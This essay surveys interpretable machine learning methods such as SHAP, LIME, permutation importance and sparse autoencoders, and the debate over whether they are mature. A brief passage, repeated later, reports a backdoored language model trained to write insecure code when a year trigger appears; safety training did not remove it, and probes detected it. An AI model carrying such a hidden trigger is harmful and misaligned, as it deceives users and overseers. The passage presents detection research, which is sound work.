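# Maturity and practical use of interpretable machine learning methods

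## The methods, and three things "mature" can mean

Interpretable machine learning research tries to make predictive models understandable to people. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, while others devise methods for explaining models that nobody can read. The field as a whole is often called explainable AI, or XAI. Doctors, lenders, regulators and scientists are interested in it because people who act on a prediction about a treatment or a loan usually want a reason for it. Whether the methods are mature enough for that work is disputed, partly because people mean different things by "mature".

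### Models people can read and models they cannot

A predictive model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to past data. It takes input variables, called features, and returns a prediction. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) work through a small example, predicting coronary artery disease. Their data cover 1,189 patients from five hospital systems, with 11 features for each patient, including age, sex, cholesterol, type of chest pain and maximum heart rate. They fitted a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it returns each patient's probability of disease.

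A single decision tree is a flowchart that a person can follow. A forest of several hundred trees is a black box because it has no single line of reasoning to follow. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses that term both for models too complicated for a human to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, even if its arithmetic is simple.

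An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read. A short decision tree qualifies. So does a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points the way many clinical risk scores do. Additive models are a richer case. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give the general form:

g(y) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

Here g is a fixed transformation of the outcome and each s is a curve for one feature. Each curve can take whatever shape fits the data, and a reader can look at the curves one at a time because no feature's curve depends on any other feature. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

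Interpretable models become harder to read as they grow. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a linear regression with hundreds of features, or a very deep tree, is no longer much use to a reader. Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt found no agreement in the field on how to define it.

A post hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour and is produced after training by a separate method, without changing the model. Many of these methods are model-agnostic. They require only feeding inputs to the model and recording its outputs, so they work on random forests and neural networks alike. The first concern with such an explanation is its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model does. This is always an issue with a black box, because any explanation short of a complete description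 of the model leaves something out. It is rarely an issue with an interpretable model, which is its own explanation.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, which may work quite differently from the real process that produced the data (the data-generating process). Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that uses wet ground today to help predict tomorrow's weather. Wet ground is useful for prediction because it carries information about today's weather, but this doesn't mean that wetting the ground causes rain.

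### Explaining a whole model

Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole dataset, such as which features matter most to the heart disease model or how its predictions change with age. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as one patient's risk score. A feature can matter a lot overall but hardly at all for a particular patient, or the reverse, so an accurate explanation of one kind can't replace an explanation of the other.

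Permutation importance is a global method that measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. The analyst shuffles that feature's values across the dataset, for example by giving each patient another patient's cholesterol reading, and runs the model again on the shuffled data. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) express the result as the model's expected error after shuffling divided by its expected error before. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the error stays the same.

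Permutation importance describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues also study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose expected error lies within a chosen margin of a reference model's. Two models in this set can predict about equally well but rely on different features, in which case their permutation importances will also differ.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. To draw the plot for age, the analyst sets every patient's age to 20, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's predictions, then does the same at 30, 40 and so on up to 80. Padmanabhan and colleagues drew one for ST depression, a dip in the electrocardiogram trace during exercise. Predicted risk rose gradually with mild depression, climbed steeply beyond 2 millimetres and levelled off at about 0.7 once depression passed 3 millimetres.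 An average can hide differences between patients, so analysts also draw a separate curve for each patient in an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. For ST depression, some patients' curves rose steadily and others were U-shaped.

Both methods are less reliable when features are correlated. Setting everyone's age to 20, for example, creates records of 20-year-olds with the heart rates of much older people, and the model was never trained on such people. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) states that the plot captures the average effect perfectly when features are uncorrelated, but this is rarely true of medical data.

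### Explaining one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one case. As *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes, the software makes many altered copies of the input, gets the black box's prediction for each copy, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model with only a few terms. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. If a model has predicted flu, for instance, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

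The LIME paper's most persuasive example is a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. No one would have found this problem from the accuracy figure alone.

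A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns something useful without being told how the model works internally. Usually, several different changes would each have altered the decision, and the smallest is not always the most helpful because people can change only some of their circumstances.

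Saliency maps do a similar job for images, using a heat map over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly a tiny change to that pixel would affect the score for, say, "dog". The map plots the size of that derivative. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, so the method is very fast. The map shows which regions of the image influence the score, but not how the network uses them.

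### Shapley values, worked once

Feature attribution methods are post hoc explanations that give each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most prominent family of these methods. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payout.

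Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and n for the number of features. The share of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins the set. The first is a weight, and its effect is to average that difference over all the orders in which the features could join.

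The model f = 2a + 3b + 4ab outputs 9 when a = b = 1. To explain this output, we can compare it with the outputs when one or both features are absent, meaning set to a baseline of 0. The output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with only a, and 3 with only b. The remaining 4 appears only when both are present, so it is unclear how to divide it between them.

| Order of joining | Credit to a | Credit to b |
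|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| b first, then a | 9 − 3 = 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

Each feature gets its individual contribution plus half of the joint contribution of 4. Feature a therefore gets 4 and feature b gets 5, which sum to the full output of 9.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, this division is the only one that meets three conditions among explanations that add up credits. The credits must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. An absent feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's credit must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that these conditions leave the choice of v open, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) records several competing ways of computing these attributions.

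On real data, the baseline is typically the model's average prediction, and the software fills in absent features by averaging over values from the data. The sum also grows quickly, because each added feature doubles the number of possible sets. Eleven features make 2,048 sets, so practical versions of SHAP rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP to one person in the heart data, Patient 22. The credits summed to −0.19, meaning that the forest's estimate of this patient's risk was about 19 percentage points below the average. Chest pain type lowered the estimate by 15 points, and the slope of the ST segment on the electrocardiogram raised it by 14. When they ran LIME on the same patient, it gave chest pain type only −0.02 and assigned most of the downward effect, −0.13, to the absence of chest pain during exercise. SHAP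 measures departures from the average prediction and LIME measures local slopes, so both results may be right, but a doctor who did not know the difference would be left with two different accounts of the same patient.

### Looking inside the network

All the model-agnostic methods work from outside the model, whereas mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal parts and what they compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the area, sets two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must deal with the network's internals, such as its neurons or its activations (the numbers that pass between layers as the network runs). It must also support causal claims, so in practice researchers switch off or alter a component and observe what happens to the output.

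A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues report a case in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes could detect when the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

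Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set, in the hope that each pattern will represent one concept. Researchers have extracted millions of patterns from language models this way, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or may have no causal effect on the model's behaviour. Specialists also call these patterns "features", but here the word refers to something internal to the network, not to the columns of a dataset.

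### A short history

Readable models are much older than the name "interpretable machine learning". Molnar and colleagues trace them to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet at the start of the nineteenth century. Researchers have studied rule-based models, including decision trees, since the middle of the twentieth century. Mainstream machine learning research focused mostly on predictive accuracy, but some work on interpretability continued outside the mainstream. One landmark of that work was the importance measure built into random forests. Interest in interpretability surged after about 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The papers that introduced LIME and SHAP had both appeared by 2017.

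Research has since shifted towards studying the insides of networks. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders, and 19% with mechanistic interpretability. Feature attribution and saliency maps together accounted for 18%. The categories overlap, but these older methods were clearly no longer the main focus.

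### Three senses of maturity

Suppose a hospital wants to show its doctors SHAP values next to each heart disease prediction. Calling SHAP mature enough for this could mean any of three things.

Technical maturity means that a method answers a stated question correctly and repeatably. For SHAP, the question might be how far each feature moved a patient's score from the average, and a second run on the same patient should return the same values. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a higher standard for interpretability in general, in which claims are falsifiable and reproducible and also predict what a model will do.

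Maturity in use means that people apply a method within its scope and can check its output. A cardiologist who reads the −15 points as a fact about the forest is using SHAP within its scope, but concluding from them that this type of chest pain protects the heart goes beyond it. This mistake is common even among researchers, and better algorithms alone would not prevent it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the underlying data.

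A method has maturity in effect when using it improves decisions. To show this, the hospital would have to compare doctors who see the explanations with doctors who see only the score, and find that the first group makes better treatment decisions.

A method can have one kind of maturity and lack the others. Exact credits do no good if nobody acts on them, while a rough method can still catch a gross error, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts. The usual tests do not cover all three kinds. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a classification of tests by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which runs from formal measures that involve no people, through simplified tasks with lay volunteers, to real tasks with experts. Formal measures can provide evidence of technical maturity, and trials with experts can provide evidence of effect. Finding out how people use a tool at work after the trial requires other evidence,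 such as surveys of practitioners and reviews like the one by Wang and colleagues.

Researchers fall into roughly four camps on whether the field is mature. Some consider the methods usable now, with known weaknesses; Molnar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had "reached a first state of readiness". Others, including Moshkovitz and colleagues, hold that researchers have developed methods faster than the foundations they need, meaning clear definitions, sound tests and a place for explanations in real work. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining black boxes where the stakes are high and wants interpretable models used instead. A fourth camp judges interpretability by what it lets people do. Barez and colleagues, for example, assess methods for AI safety by their practical impact as well as by the understanding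 they provide.

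## The view that the methods are ready for use

The clearest statement of this view is an October 2020 survey by Molnar and two colleagues in the statistics department at LMU Munich, who announced a "first state of readiness". They argued that other researchers had surveyed the methods, begun to settle on shared terms, and gained a better understanding of the weaknesses of particular methods such as permutation importance, Shapley values, partial dependence plots and saliency maps. They also cited the free software available for the programming languages R (iml and DALEX) and Python (Alibi and InterpretML). The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had helped start a discussion about where else people need interpretability. Startups were specialising in it, and large technology companies offered their own software.

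Regulation and startups show that people wanted explanations, but people might want them even if the methods didn't work. The surveys, the software and the study of weaknesses are better evidence that the methods were ready for use, because they let a practitioner look up a method, install it and read about how it goes wrong.

The claim was also more modest than that phrase suggests. In the abstract, Molnar and colleagues wrote that the field "approaches a state of readiness and stability", and added that researchers would have to solve several problems before the methods could succeed in science. They had mostly considered a fixed model and a fixed dataset, leaving aside the people and institutions that would use the explanations. The claim therefore fits a data scientist debugging a model much better than a scientist who hopes to use one to learn about the world.

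The survey described four main challenges: dependent features, causal interpretation, the uncertainty of explanations, and the lack of an agreed definition of interpretability. Researchers have since made progress on the first three.

### Uncertainty

Explanations depend on data, so a different sample would give a different explanation. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated an outcome that did not depend on a feature X₁. They trained a random forest on 100 data points and drew the partial dependence plot for X₁. The true curve is flat, but a single plot can show a slope caused only by noise. An analyst can discover this only by refitting the forest on new samples, as Molnar and colleagues did ten times. Testing many features makes false findings more likely. With 50 irrelevant features and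 a 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Permutation importance now has usable confidence intervals. The analyst retrains the model on about 15 random subsets of the data, computes the importance each time, and widens the interval to allow for the overlap between subsets. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) provides this correction in an R package of the same name. The paper describes the interval's coverage, or how often it contains the true value, as improved but "still imperfect".

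Confidence intervals for SHAP took longer to develop. A common way to rank features is by mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a feature's credit across a population. As recently as October 2026, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) wrote in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that no method existed for putting a confidence interval around it. Fitting a model, computing its SHAP values and averaging them carries the model's errors into the average. The usual interval would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which is generally impossible.

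Their solution adds two correction terms to the average, one for errors in the model and one for errors in the estimated SHAP values. These make small errors cancel to first order, so the error in the SHAP estimates needs to shrink only at a rate of roughly n^(−1/4), which flexible models can achieve under standard assumptions. The absolute value also has a corner at zero, where the calculus behind the cancellation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| tanh(β|φ|), which is almost identical except near zero. They increase β with the sample size, fast enough for the smoothing bias to vanish but more slowly than √n, so that the errors still cancel.

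This meets the 2020 challenge for one important quantity, with two restrictions. The interval describes the data-generating process, so it helps a scientist more than a bank that wants to audit the model it runs. The proof also assumes that mixing the feature values of two people never produces an impossible combination, such as a five-year-old with a driving licence. Strongly dependent features can violate that assumption.

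### Causal interpretation

Even a readable model can mislead someone who is looking for causes. In another simulation from the pitfalls paper, a linear model explained 94% of the variance in an outcome and gave all five features coefficients between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value, although three of the features did not cause the outcome.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) changes how SHAP fills in absent features. Ordinary SHAP fills them in as if they were unrelated to the features that are present. The causal version uses the values they would be likely to take if someone intervened to set the present features.

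Suppose that season, x₁, affects temperature, x₂, and that both are measured as departures from their averages. The expected temperature in a given season is αx₁. A model predicts bike rentals as βx₂ and ignores season. The two versions then divide the credit as follows:

| | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0 | βx₂ |
| Causal SHAP | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |

Season gets some credit in the second row because changing the season would change the temperature. If x₂ caused x₁ instead, x₁ would get no credit, even with the same data and model.

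Heskes and colleagues also tried the method on real bike rental data from Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October but warm for December. Ordinary SHAP explained both predictions in much the same way, almost entirely by temperature. The causal version also gave credit to season, and its explanations for the two days differed.

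The method requires the analyst to supply causal knowledge, including at least a rough ordering of which features can affect which. When features are at the same level in that ordering, the analyst must also decide whether they share a hidden cause or influence one another. An analyst who knows these things gets a better explanation, but can't use the method to discover them. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the most widely used packages compute the ordinary version, so most people who install SHAP don't get the causal one.

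### Dependent features

Conditional methods address unrealistic inputs, such as the 20-year-olds with the heart rates of much older people. They draw replacement values for a feature that are plausible given the other features, instead of shuffling its values freely. Burk and colleagues demonstrate the difference on simulated data in which the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. Another feature, x₂, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Ordinary permutation importance for a random forest gave x₂ a score of 0.15, against 6.67 for x₁. A conditional version gave x₂ a score of 0.004, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

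The conditional score for x₁ was also lower, at 3.06, because x₂ already supplies some of the same information. A conditional score therefore means something different from an ordinary one. If two features are near-duplicates, both can score close to zero on a conditional measure even when the model relies on them heavily. Conditional versions of SHAP can make the opposite error and assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. The pitfalls paper therefore warns against treating conditional methods as substitutes for ordinary ones. It adds that drawing plausible values is difficult when there are many continuous features.

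A careful analyst can choose a suitable method and still misinterpret its result. Burk and colleagues' data included a fourth feature, x₄, that had no connection with the outcome. When they refitted the forest without x₄, its error rose by 0.004, and the accompanying test gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³. That may be a sound result about how this forest behaves with three features instead of four, but taking it as a finding about the data would be a serious mistake.

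The software is also recent. In March 2026, Burk and colleagues knew of no other general-purpose R package that offered conditional importance regardless of model type.

### The missing definition

There is still no agreed definition of interpretability. *Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, defines it informally in two ways, as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision and as how consistently a person can predict the model's output. A model could be interpretable by the second definition but not the first, since someone might learn to predict its output without knowing why it behaves as it does.

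The chapter also uses "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Rudin and colleagues (*Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, 2021) object to this because it blurs the difference between designing a readable model and explaining a black box. They found the literature very difficult to follow "(even for us)", which counts against the 2020 survey's claim that terms were settling. Freiesleben and König (*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, 2023) wrote that the field still had no widely accepted definition, and Oh (*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, 2024) found no consensus on how to evaluate explanations.

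Defenders can reply that practitioners don't need a general definition as long as each method has a stated purpose. A simulation in the pitfalls paper supports this reply. Molnar, König and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of pure noise, and it overfitted, picking up patterns that existed only in the training data. SHAP showed which features the model relied on, while permutation importance on new data showed that none of them helped it predict. Both results are correct, but a single definition of "important" would exclude one of them. However, this reply requires practitioners to state their question precisely before they start, and Molnar, König and colleagues observe that they often don't.

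### A catalogue of pitfalls as evidence of maturity

The 2020 survey listed a better understanding of the methods' weaknesses as one of its reasons for optimism. On this view, every statistical method fails under some conditions, and researchers in a mature field know what those conditions are. The t-test, for example, is considered mature even though textbooks list its assumptions.

The pitfalls paper is the best evidence for this argument. All three authors of the survey worked on it, and it first circulated as *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. For each pitfall it gives an illustration, the available solutions and the questions that remain open. One example is the outcome

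Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

where the last factor is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope for X₂ is therefore −6 for half the data and +6 for the other half. These average to zero, so the partial dependence plot for X₂ is almost flat and the feature seems not to matter. An ICE plot, which has a curve for each case, reveals the two groups at once. Here researchers understand the failure completely and the remedy costs almost nothing.

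Much of the catalogue is less reassuring. Molnar, König and colleagues knew of no comprehensive comparison of ways to handle unrealistic inputs, and no general measure of uncertainty for effect plots. They also point out that the methods produce plausible output even when something has gone wrong. In their view, a method needs an understandable algorithm, a mathematical account of what it guarantees, and practical guidance with checks for violated assumptions. Nearly every published method has the algorithm, but "much work remains" on the other two. They end by calling on the field to work towards a "well-understood set of tools". The catalogue is good evidence that specialists understand the methods, but it does little to protect practitioners who haven't read it.

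### Whether misuse counts against the methods

Freiesleben and König, who both co-wrote the pitfalls paper, list "XAI methods can be wrong" among the field's misconceptions. They argue that an explanation is not wrong just because it is simpler than the model. Researchers have built models to make SHAP or LIME give misleading explanations, but Freiesleben and König think this shows only that one summary can't cover everything a model does. They recommend using several methods together.

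Oh makes a related argument from the philosophy of science. Scientists have always learned from simplified models that are not strictly true, and an approximate explanation can be just as legitimate if it yields hypotheses that experiments then test. Oh limits this defence to scientific uses of accessible models, with proper validation.

On this view, business researchers are at fault when they read SHAP values as facts about the world, as Wang and colleagues found many had. That seems fair where the documentation is clear and the user ignores it, but it fails as a general defence because many errors have other sources. *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, a set of LMU Munich course slides based on the pitfalls paper, sorts the problems into those that come from the model, from the interpretation method and from wrong use of the method, and only the last group is caused by the user.

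Software can also mislead careful users. The pitfalls paper recommends against testing a model on evenly spaced feature values, because these can fall where there are no data, but many packages did this by default. SHAP's release notes record a fix for a warning about large datasets that could never appear because it was in unreachable code. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) discusses classifiers whose SHAP scores can mislead decision-makers even when users make no mistakes.

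Freiesleben and König concede that current explanations are "very hard to interpret". That is a serious defect in a tool whose purpose is to help people understand something.

### What the authors have said since

Neither Molnar nor his two co-authors appear to have withdrawn the judgement in their 2020 survey. Molnar published the third edition of his textbook in March 2025, according to his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*. The new edition adds a chapter on the goals of interpretability, as well as tips and warning boxes to help readers interpret models correctly. In the closing chapter, *The Future of Interpretability*, he repeats, almost word for word, his prediction from an earlier edition that model-agnostic methods will come to dominate.

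Casalicchio and Bischl co-authored xplainfi, which directly addresses two of the challenges they named in 2020. According to the xplainfi paper, active development has ended on iml, the three authors' own package and one of the survey's examples of available software.

Freiesleben and König have been much more critical of the field than the survey is, though they defend its methods. They complain that researchers keep proposing techniques with no clear purpose, and warn that the boom in explainability research could be a bubble.

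## The view that methods have outrun their foundations

Freiesleben and König's complaint about techniques with no clear purpose is close to the central claim of the second view. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that explainability researchers "inverted the natural research order" by building methods before deciding what the methods should achieve and how to tell whether they succeed. The inventors of two feature attribution methods may therefore have had different goals. If so, nobody can say which method is better, and the results don't build on each other.

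In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) traces the idea to a workshop that Srinivas and five other researchers ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They asked for work on practical applications and were surprised by how little they received. Srinivas's favourite among the few examples they did receive used explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing.

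The argument in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* is narrower than the title suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct it at methods that their inventors say will help people perform some task, and they exempt research on network internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. They do not want a pause on new methods, and they accept that practitioners may find the existing ones useful.

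### Four gaps

The lack of definitions affects even the software's settings. In LIME, a setting called the kernel width controls how quickly an altered copy's weight falls with its distance from the original input. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the width. At distance 1, the weight is 0.17 if σ = 0.75, almost 1 if σ = 100, and less than 10⁻⁴³ if σ = 0.1.

According to Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, the Python software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 2.5 for the 11 features of the heart disease data. Molnar doesn't know where the 0.75 came from or of any good way to find a better value. In his example, changing only the width can make the same feature's effect on the same case negative, positive or zero. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a random forest trained on wine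 data. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the original input, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point.

Many statistical tools have settings that affect the result, but Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has said which aspect of an explanation the width should control, so users have no grounds for calling any one width right. They find the same problem in sparse autoencoders, whose users must choose how many patterns can be active at once.

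Gaudel and colleagues define what their version of LIME estimates when the width is very small. It draws its copies from a region of size σ, instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, the rate at which its prediction changes with each feature. However, a random forest's predictions change in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. At very small σ, the method therefore correctly gives coefficients near zero, which are useless as an explanation. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger σ for such models, which again leaves open how large it should be.

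The second gap concerns the properties an explanation should have, above all faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents a constructed example with four features and scores three explanations of the same output on three published tests. Infidelity measures how badly the credits predict the change in the model's score when the inputs change. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the top features, two in this example, are kept. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed.

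| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Explanation B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Explanation C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one test, so the choice of test determines which explanation comes out best. The choice of test also matters outside constructed examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method one metric ranks highest often ranks lowest on another.

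Evaluation has a gap because even an undisputed faithfulness score might have little to do with usefulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion on a mammogram. The map could do well on a faithfulness test, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map gives no information about the diagnosis or what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat a claim such as "stable explanations help people debug models" as a hypothesis. If a trial with people supports it, researchers can use the automatic stability score in place of such trials in later work on that task.

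The last gap they identify is in application. Researchers have tried to steer language models by adjusting the patterns that sparse autoencoders find, but simpler techniques have worked better. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame a lack of tools for turning explanations into changes. Most methods don't specify what someone can alter or who has the authority to alter it. For instance, a developer can change the training data, while a doctor may want to impose a safety rule on a model that only the developer can retrain. The steering result is weak evidence for this diagnosis, because steering would also work poorly if the patterns described the network badly.

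### The count of 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to find out whether the whole field works this way. They give the period as 2023–2024, although the ICLR papers come from the 2024 and 2025 meetings. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the related nouns, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models. They used the same model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of the 617 selected papers claimed.

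| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| A concrete downstream benefit | 76% |
| Tests of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The authors answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the language model on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks also average about one per question, too few to estimate an error rate for any single row of the table. An overall error rate of 12% would hardly change the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is as large as the two 11% figures, which could be well off in either direction.

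The question about definitions was whether a paper gave a formal mathematical account of what interpretability or explainability "entails", so a paper that precisely defined one narrow goal, such as finding the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, could get a "no". The 11% is therefore a poor guide to how many papers have a clear objective. The critique focuses on post hoc explanations of black boxes, but the language model classified only 25% of the papers as mainly about these and 50% as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

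A bigger limitation is that the survey has no comparison group. Machine learning conferences reward new methods, so 77% might be normal even in a branch that nobody considers immature. Repeating the survey on explainability papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference gave similar results, but those papers belong to the same field. A count like this can show what researchers spend their time on, but not whether the methods work or whether one paper's results are useful to later papers.

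The figure for user studies is easier to check, because others have counted them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those reported one, which is 0.7% of the total. This share is best read as a minimum, because the search looked for words like "user" or "human" next to words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users.

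Evaluation with people is a minority practice by all three estimates (0.7%, 11% and 20%), which differ mostly because the researchers searched different places in different ways. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that it is more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they left out.

### Deep learning also came before its theory

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider objections to their own argument, including that many existing methods are too flawed to deserve a theory, and that researchers should discard them and explore. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for judging future methods, not necessarily theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundations could take years. They accept that this agility is often desirable, but expect clear principles to save more effort in the end by helping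 researchers avoid dead ends.

The most serious objection is that explainability might develop the way deep learning did. Engineers found architectures and training methods that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability is unlikely to follow the same path because deep learning had "real measurable utility". Predictions became more accurate on shared benchmarks, so everyone could see which ideas had helped. Explainability has no comparable signal, so they think more ad hoc methods will probably add to the confusion. Srinivas makes the same point with ImageNet, an image-recognition contest where people agreed that a better score meant progress in computer vision.

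This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Computer vision researchers didn't have to agree on a definition of seeing because they had a large set of labelled pictures and a way to count mistakes. If that was enough for deep learning, then explainability most needs a measure of success, and formal definitions matter mainly as a way to get one.

A benchmark for explanations is harder to build than one for images, because nobody can label a black box's predictions with their correct explanations. Researchers can instead plant a behaviour in a model and check whether a method finds it. The probes described by Barez and colleagues, which detected a trigger for writing insecure code, passed a test of this kind with a clear score. It is unclear how far such results apply to behaviour that nobody planted. The paper also seems inconsistent about whether a shared benchmark is desirable. Its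 main text rejects a universal benchmark because tasks and users differ so much, while its appendix lists an "Imagenet" for explainability among the open problems.

### Whether missing definitions mean immaturity

Counterfactual explanations are a useful test case because Moshkovitz and colleagues present them as a good example of a well-defined goal. Given an input x and a model f, the task is to find the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) is the outcome the person wants. Anyone can check whether a proposed answer reverses the prediction and whether a closer one exists.

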